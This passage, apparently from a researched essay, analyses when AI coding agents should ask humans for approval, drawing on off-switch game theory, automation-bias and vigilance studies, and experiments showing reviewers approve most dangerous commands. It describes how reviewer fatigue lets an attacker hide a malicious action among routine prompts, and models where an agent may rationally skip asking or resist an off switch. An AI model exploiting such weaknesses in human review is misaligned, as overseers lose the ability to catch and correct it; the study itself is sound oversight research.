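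Asking a human can also be worth its cost and still leave most of the expected loss in place. In the $100,000 case, review cuts the expected loss per action from $100 to $86.40. If a backup that the agent can't reach reduced the $100,000 loss to $1,000, the expected loss per action would fall to $1, and asking would no longer be worth its cost.

Expected loss is a poor guide when a single loss would end the business, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria. A shop that couldn't survive without its order records has reason to have its agent ask even when the calculation slightly favors not asking. Incentives are also a problem, because the developer who sets the threshold bears B and c, while customers bear part of L.

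### Who estimates the risk

Some published rules for when an agent should ask are special cases of this condition in which the reviewer is always right. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models an agent that either acts on its own answer or passes the question to a person, whose answer is assumed to be correct. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error). For a $0.50 review and a $1,000 error, the threshold is 99.95%. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm has a 99.9% chance of being right, so under this rule it should ask. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, the same prompt costs more than it saves on average.

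*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies similar reasoning to content moderation. A second model estimates how likely a language model's verdict on a post is to be correct, and the system weighs the cost of an undetected error against the cost of human review. Here too, the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error sent to them. The second model's inputs include whether the doubt comes from missing evidence or from a gap in the moderation policy. This distinction seems useful for agents too, because a person can settle a gap in the policy but may know no more than the model when evidence is missing.

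Any such rule needs an estimate of p, which agents are not good at making. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. The models were right 75% to 80% of the time on average, but their readiness to act implied that they estimated their own accuracy at 76% to 97%. They also differed widely in how sure they had to be before acting. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to ask or act when its accuracy was about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano when its accuracy was 91%.

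GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 65% of the time. This rose to 87% when it was told that an error was four times as bad as asking and was allowed to reason for longer. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on worked examples made its choices almost perfect, as long as the prompt included the probability that the prediction was correct. Without that figure, the model generated its own, and its score fell to about 84%. So a model can learn the calculation fairly easily but still needs to be given the probability.

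All eight models are much less capable than the models that run today's best coding agents, which may be better at judging themselves. But the agent in the shop has a harder job, because it has to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. A test in which models are wrong a fifth of the time is little evidence of whether they can do this.

### Attention runs out

The condition treats the catch rate as fixed, but reviewers catch a smaller share of dangerous commands as they answer more prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

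Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in an afternoon. If it asks about all of them and the reviewer gets tired, the reviewer catches 5% of the harmful ones. Now suppose an automated filter picks out ten actions for review, including 90% of the harmful ones. The reviewer stays fresh and catches 17% of the harmful actions they review, so the overall share caught is 0.9 × 0.17, or 15.3%, about three times as high with a tenth as many requests.

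This slightly understates how well asking about everything would work, because the reviewer would be fresh for the early prompts. But even at 17% for the first fifty prompts and 5% for the rest, the average would be 11%.

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.17 also assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the human reviewer's. The share of harmful actions caught would be 17% if the reviewer recognised only those that the filter also finds, and could be as low as 7% if the reviewer were best at recognising those that the filter misses. Anthropic's figures suggest that the mistakes overlap. The testers stopped about 15% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it let through.

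With a reviewer this weak, it's not obvious why the filter should pass its ten actions to a person at all instead of blocking them. For a loss of $100,000 and the other inputs as before, the expected results per 100 actions are:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped | Loss avoided | Cost of reviews and mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 100 | 5% | $500 | $65 |
| Ask about the ten that the filter picks | 15.3% | $1,530 | $6.50 |
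| Block the ten that the filter picks | 90% | $9,000 | $50 |

Blocking is much better than asking here because the reviewer approves most of the harmful actions that the filter finds. Asking would be better only if the reviewer had information that the filter lacked, or if each mistaken refusal cost more than about $780, as it might if the agent were repairing the shop's website during a sale.

Prompts about trivial actions also lower the catch rate on later prompts, a cost that c leaves out. If the catch rate falls in a straight line from 17% to 5% over fifty prompts, one extra prompt at the start of a long session slightly lowers the catch rate for each prompt that follows. These reductions add up to 12 percentage points. If each later prompt concerns an action with an expected loss of $100, the extra prompt adds $12 in expected losses, which is 24 times the value of the reviewer's time.

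*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) builds this effect into a model of an approval gate. The model uses 125 coding-agent actions, which Turan labelled by hand as safe (42), needing approval (52) or needing to be blocked (31). Most are deliberately hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the gate sends every action at or above a chosen threshold to a human for approval.

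The reviewer in the model is a formula. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, 60% by the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan then varied the threshold and counted how many dangerous actions got through, either because the gate never asked or because the reviewer was too tired to notice.

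| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the gate always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Beyond the safest rate of asking, more prompts let more dangerous actions through. The extra prompts are mostly about safe actions, and they push dangerous ones later in the queue, where the reviewer is less reliable. Turan scored the same gate without modelling fatigue, counting a missed action of the worst kind as fifty times as bad as a needless prompt. The best-scoring policy was then to ask about almost everything, because extra prompts didn't make the reviewer less reliable.

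An attacker can also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, fifty routine actions are enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time if the gate requires human approval for about 88% of them. If it requires approval for about 26%, the attack fails until there are about a hundred routine actions. With 250, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time under either policy.

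Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from the assumed curve and that no people took part. Three language-model personas checked the labels, and they agreed only moderately. The formula doesn't include recovery after a break. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The testers' declining catch rate supports the direction of the effect, but the result doesn't justify setting a real gate to 64%.

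### Why a machine might choose to ask

In these models, the designer decides when the agent must ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a machine that pursues a person's interests would ask without being forced to.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that is considering an action worth some amount U to a human, but doesn't know U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

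A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot gets the benefit of a good action and avoids the harm of a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot gains from having an off switch because the human's use of it gives the robot information about U.

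Suppose an agent thinks that deleting some files has a 90% chance of saving the developer $20 of work and a 10% chance of destroying $100 of a colleague's work. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $100, or $8 on average. Waiting for a rational, well-informed developer is worth 0.9 × $20, or $18 on average, because the developer would block the deletion if it would destroy the colleague's work.

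The advantage of waiting shrinks when the human makes mistakes. With free reviews, the gain from waiting is p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B, as in the earlier condition, where L is now the $100 loss and B the $20 saving. If the developer has a catch rate of 13.6% and a false refusal rate of 3%, waiting gains $0.82. If the developer refuses 3% of all requests without looking at them, waiting loses $0.24, and an agent acting in the developer's interests would go ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

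When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from waiting, Δ, is

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here E[π′] is how strongly, on average, the human's approval responds to the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess (C no longer stands for Turan's capacity). Waiting is a better choice when the robot is more uncertain and when the human's answers depend on the facts. A robot does better by acting without waiting if it is nearly sure of a good result and the human is erratic.

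Designers can't fix this just by making the robot very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Their model of human error is also optimistic, because it assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. That seems unlikely for a developer clicking through a stream of prompts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of human error and any beliefs, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes more narrowly that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

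*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* relaxes two more assumptions, that asking for feedback has no downside and that the game lasts one round. When asking has a downside, the best robot sometimes acts on an uncertain plan without asking. Most people would want this from a household robot, which would be useless if it asked before picking up each mug. People judge small steps more reliably than long plans, but approving every small step means answering far more questions. Over many rounds, a robot that is told to shut down after one bad proposal may do better by staying on and proposing something else. Giving the human "wait" as a third answer solves this, much as refusing with a comment lets Claude Code try another approach.

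The human may also lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an assistant has code that deletes files. The code is equally likely to suit the old or the new version of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code suits, but only the human knows which version the computer runs. Running matching code earns 3 points on the old version and 5 on the new. Running old code on the new version fails harmlessly and loses 1 point, while running new code on the old version crashes the computer and loses 5.

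If the assistant always asks, the human does best by approving on the new version and refusing on the old, which earns 1 point on average. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 points by asking only about new code and running old code without asking, because old code can at worst fail harmlessly. This is true even though the human is perfectly rational.

The result depends on the assistant not telling the human which code it has. If the prompt included this information, the human could approve only the good combinations, for an average of 2 points, and always asking would be best. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that either side can make every decision without loss if the other shares everything it has observed. In some of their games, however, partial improvements, such as giving the human more information or allowing a limited message, make the best assistant defer less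 often.

### When both sides choose

In the off-switch game, a human who gets a question always considers it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets the human choose whether to do so, and extends the game to tasks with many steps. At each step, an already trained agent proposes an action. The AI side chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

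In the game, the human can't stop an AI that acts without asking, even while watching it. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to isolate the AI's incentive to defer. It is therefore a poor model of Claude Code's Manual mode, where the program requires the agent to ask first, but a better model of an agent that works while the developer is away.

Their main theorem is that if switching from asking to playing at some step makes the AI better off, it can't make the human worse off. This requires two assumptions:

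- The interaction is a Markov potential game. One shared function rises or falls by exactly as much as a player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour alone.
- Being asked less often doesn't hurt the human in ways that the shared function leaves out. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption. It could fail for a trainee who learns from the prompts.

The simplest way to satisfy both is to give the AI and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then close to trivial, because whatever raises the AI's reward raises the human's by the same amount. The difficulty is in specifying the reward, since someone has to define which actions are unsafe in which situations, while the off-switch game assumes that people can't fully write down what they want.

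If the human's and the AI's rewards can each differ from a shared reward by up to κ at each step, then when the AI gains by switching from asking to playing (acting without asking), the switch can reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 400κ, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks unless the two rewards are very close.

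Overman and Bayati prove two more results for a human and an agent that share a reward. If some combination of their choices is completely safe, one of the safe combinations needs the least oversight, and neither side can improve on it by making a safe change alone. Performance on the original task also falls by a limited amount if each correction sets the task back only slightly. This limit doesn't hold if the human can correct the agent only by shutting it down and the shutdown sets the task back a lot.

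The researchers tested the approach in two simulations. In one, they put lava in the way of an agent that had already learned a route across a grid. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. After training, the agent reached its goal without touching the lava, with both sides intervening at about 28% of steps.

The other simulation used 144 tool-use scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions don't specify for how long. Two separately trained versions of one language model played the AI and the human. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human stepped in at similar rates.

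Neither test involved people, and the simulated overseer never tired. In the tool-use scenarios, asking and overseeing together guaranteed a safe next step, a catch rate of 100%. The grid world also had a 100% catch rate. An unsafe step there loses 50 points and a round of asking and overseeing loses 0.2, so if only the current step counts, asking is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 0.4%. With a reviewer who caught 13.6% of unsafe steps, asking would be worthwhile only above about 2.9%, and most unsafe steps would still go ahead.

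## Experiments on monitoring automation before AI agents

The catch rates in these models are assumptions or come from a single experiment. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people monitor machines, first with radar displays and simulated cockpits and later with computer warnings. Their results help explain why a competent person can look at a problem and miss it. Psychologists have also tested some of the remedies now proposed for AI agents.

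### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study radar operators, who had to spot faint, infrequent signals for hours at a time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had servicemen watch a pointer move one small step per second around a blank clock face. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times in each half-hour at irregular intervals.

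The men missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and did only slightly worse over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It mostly disappeared when the men alternated half-hours of watching and rest, or when Mackworth told them after each jump whether they had caught it.

A developer who watches an agent's log scroll past has much the same task as Mackworth's servicemen. An approval prompt makes the task easier because the agent waits for an answer, so there is no brief signal to miss. But harmful actions are still rare, and people miss rare things more often even without a time limit. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained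 one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, because they had got used to finding nothing and gave up sooner.

### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people catch malfunctions that an automatic monitoring system misses. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

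After about 20 minutes, the people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those whose system varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this automation-induced complacency. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. So complacency seems to depend on having other work that competes for attention, such as when a developer writes code in one window while answering an agent's prompts in another.

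The benefit of varying reliability gives some support to planting known errors in an agent's output, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to keep reviewers alert. An older objection is that operators will stop trusting a computer if engineers make it fail more often. A harmless planted error that the employer reveals straight afterwards might avoid this loss of trust, but Parasuraman and colleagues didn't test it.

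### Missing problems and following bad advice

Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. A commission error is following the aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The best-known experiment on both is reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail.

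Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on the map or when a gauge entered a red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

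Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it left out, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid gave wrong instructions on the other six events, and students who had it followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one of these students followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as an alarming sign about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, as these averages show (the middle row is the last row minus the first).

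| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the other twelve events. If a mistake on those twelve had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid. For an agent with access to a production database, such a mistake could be thousands of times as harmful as an ordinary one.

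Skitka also asked whether people saw the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or never looked at it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine to shut down. The students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people don't check the other evidence.

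If a prompt's description doesn't match its command, the contradiction is visible on the screen, but a user may still miss it, as people did with the simulator's gauges. A prompt that stated the contradiction outright ("The description says test, but this command deletes production") would be closer to the written scenario, which people handled well. But the students in that study had only one hypothetical decision to think about at a time, so a busy developer might do worse.

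### Remedies that failed

In a second simulator study, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, telling students in training that they must verify every instruction, and giving them a partner to help monitor all made no measurable difference. Students taught about omission and commission errors did better, following an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. However, they missed just as many of the events that the aid did not announce.

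The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic. It concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's finding that people still followed over 40% of the wrong instructions after her best training.

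The failure of pairs in Skitka's experiment is weak evidence against rules that require two approvers, such as the EU AI Act's rule on biometric identification. The Act requires reviewers to check separately, but Skitka's pairs shared one screen, only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through.

### What automation takes away

The experiments so far ask whether a person notices a problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked whether the person could do anything about it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators had once controlled the process by hand and now watched a computer do it. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation removes what the operator needs for that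 job:

- Practice. Physical skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves. Yet taking over usually means that something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than before.
- Awareness of the current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information.
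- Early signs of trouble. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until the fault is too large to control.

Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem. The name is a little confusing, because these operators are formally in or on the loop and have full authority to intervene, but they have lost track of the process or lost the skill to run it. A developer who has let an agent manage the shop's databases for a year may have every password and still not remember how to restore a backup.

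Bainbridge also thought that monitoring a computer's decisions could be an "impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, a person can't check its decisions by making them again. At best, the person can judge whether the results seem acceptable. That may be enough for destructive actions, because the developer doesn't have to follow an agent's reasoning about database performance to know that the agent shouldn't delete the customers' orders.

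Her remedies included short periods of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems whose failures are obvious. She wanted shutdown to be automatic where it was simple and cheap. She added that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

The argument in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* draws on other people's studies. Endsley and Kiris tested part of it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), in which people made navigation decisions with help from an expert system that later failed. Those who relied on it most understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from active work to passive watching. The experiment was too short to show skills fading over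 months, so it supports Bainbridge's point about awareness better than her point about practice.

In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012), Baxter and colleagues reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology. They found that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. They also found a new one in cloud computing, where cheap resources let developers bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems.

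### Security warnings

Browser and phone warnings are probably the closest precedent for approval prompts. They interrupt people who are trying to do something else, and they are usually false alarms.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured habituation in the same people over time. The first of its two experiments used brain scans and eye tracking while participants viewed warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. It fell much less when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

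In the second experiment, which lasted three weeks, participants installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested, some of them risky. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings changed in appearance. This suggests that people will quickly pay less attention to a coding agent's prompts, which look the same all day, and that varying their appearance might help. Three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes as well.

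However, people do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. Users continued past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. They continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings that a connection might not be secure, but only 33% of Firefox's. The two browsers also had different users, so the design of the warnings may not explain the whole gap.

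Felt and colleagues then tested new designs for Chrome's connection warning in a field experiment, *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). The new version used simpler text, made the safe choice a prominent button and hid the option to continue until users clicked a link. The share of users who stayed away from the site rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The researchers had also wanted people to understand the warning, but reported that they failed at this.

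An approval prompt that copied this design would probably get more refusals. That would raise the catch rate, but if reviewers understood no more than before, it would also raise the false refusal rate. Chrome could accept that because most people lose little by leaving a website. An agent isn't much use if its user refuses half its harmless commands, so the design would suit only the few prompts where a mistake would do serious damage.

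### Advice from an AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

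People changed 23% of their answers. When the advice came from the AI, those who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing an answer. The chance peaked at 25% among people with some background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. Switching isn't always an error, because the advice was often right. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, so following advice could be sensible. The curve shows who follows an AI's advice most often, whether or not the advice is right.

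*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar in both.

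Cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the survey described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped.

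At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The public survey also took place three years earlier, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. If skill at the task explains most of the gap, a company choosing someone to approve an agent's database commands should care more about how well that person knows databases than how much they know about AI.

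### When the pair does worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared the performance of people, AI systems and the two together on the same task. They expressed differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

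People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions. The average effect was positive in tasks where they created something, such as text, but there were too few of these studies to be sure.

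The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them are several generations old. If the pattern still holds, the improvement in AI since then weakens the case for human review, because AI is now better than people at more tasks.

The meta-analysis is weaker evidence against approval prompts than it might seem. Most of the experiments measured how often the final answers were right, while a prompt before a destructive action is meant to prevent a rare but very harmful mistake. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop one such mistake. The reviewer may also know something the agent doesn't, whereas in many of the experiments the person and the AI had much the same information.

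### From cockpits to coding agents

The effects of rarity, repetition and divided attention are likely to carry over to AI agents, because they come from the people doing the monitoring and have appeared with very different machines. The sizes of these effects are much less likely to carry over. The automated aid in Skitka's experiment was wrong or silent on 12 of 100 events, far more often than a good coding agent attempts something destructive, and her students had practised for only ten minutes.

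Bainbridge worried that the operators of her time were relying on skills from years of manual control, which the next generation wouldn't have. Many people who use coding agents differ from those operators because they never learned the equivalent skills, and they approve commands they couldn't have written. An hour of manual work each week wouldn't solve this problem, since they have no earlier skill to restore.

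The machines in these experiments also handled a much narrower range of tasks than AI agents do. Every event in the simulator had one correct response, which participants could find by glancing at a gauge that was always right. An agent can propose almost any command, and checking it may take several minutes. The reviewer may also have to rely on the agent's own summary of what it has done. Reviewers are therefore probably less accurate than Skitka's students, but they have more time than pilots, since most commands can wait while they look something up.

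Finally, the older systems failed in ways their designers could mostly list. Pilots can practise for an engine fire because engineers know what one looks like. But in 1983 Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, and recommended training operators in general problem-solving strategies. That advice suits agents well, since their failures vary with the task and can change when the developer installs a new model. An operator who has spent months learning where one version tends to go wrong may look in the wrong places after an update.

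## Experiments on approving the actions of AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have measured how well people supervise AI agents. In some experiments, people approve or refuse an agent's next action, and in others they watch the agent work or check its output. In the four studies that report an overall catch rate, people stopped between 14% and 76% of the bad actions, and the largest study had the lowest rate.

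### One dangerous command

The 13.6% catch rate in the earlier calculations comes from Anthropic's August 2026 experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

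The testers refused the command 143 times. Anthropic's automated reviewer, given the same commands, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. As sessions went on, the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, while the reviewer's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person approved and allowed 6 that a person refused. By subtraction, the reviewer and a person both caught 143 − 6 = 137 commands, and neither caught 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

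| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. People stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, compared with about 16 expected at their usual rate. A shortfall that large would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, so people probably do tend to miss the same commands as the reviewer.

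This gain does not justify its cost. If one action in a thousand is harmful and each prompt costs $0.65, as assumed earlier, asking a person about everything the reviewer allows costs about $114,000 for each extra dangerous command stopped. That is slightly more than the example shop would lose if its production database were destroyed.

As in the earlier comparison of filters, most of the commands that the model flagged would go through if a person could overrule it. People who decided as the testers did would stop only 137 of these commands, fewer than if they had reviewed every command without the model. The testers did not know which commands the model had flagged, and a person who did know would presumably look harder at them.

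The 13.6% rate may not apply to developers in general. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and developers might be more careful when they see the name of their own production database. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. The testers' level of expertise is also unclear. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog calls them "paid developers". Someone who rarely uses a command line could read a destructive command carefully and still not recognise it as destructive.

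Habituation probably explains part of the fall from 17% to 5%, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered fifty prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands its model would have blocked in these sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. As Willison pointed out, the model would also have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. These problems weaken the case for the automated reviewer more than they weaken the finding that people approved 910 clearly dangerous commands, which doesn't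 depend on how the model performed.

### Asking every time, asking sometimes, and setting rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 American adults who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

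Yan compared three designs:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person. The ten included all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people set rules before the day began. For spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first, or never do it.

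| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% (96 of 238) | 46% (142 of 308) | 67% (133 of 199) |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants mostly used the rules to put decisions off, even though writing them in advance gave people a chance to decide calmly. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". In this scripted day "never" would have had no downside, because the assistant had no legitimate reason to read anything private, though participants couldn't have known that when they chose.

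They then approved most of the actions referred to them. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The 67% approval rate isn't quite comparable with the others, because "never" rules had already blocked some actions that those people would have refused. Counting those blocked actions, 60% of overreach actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people were asked to approve every action. Yan can't say why. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already been careful, but that is a guess.

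The group with the automated reviewer is the better test of whether a filter helps. Its members knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, and seven of their ten prompts concerned overreach. They also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8 for people who saw everything. They still approved 46% of the overreach, so seeing fewer prompts, all about doubtful actions, did not measurably improve their judgment. One reason may be that 18 prompts are too few to tire anybody, so there was no fatigue for a filter to reduce. Another may be that the prompts didn't include what the model had found doubtful.

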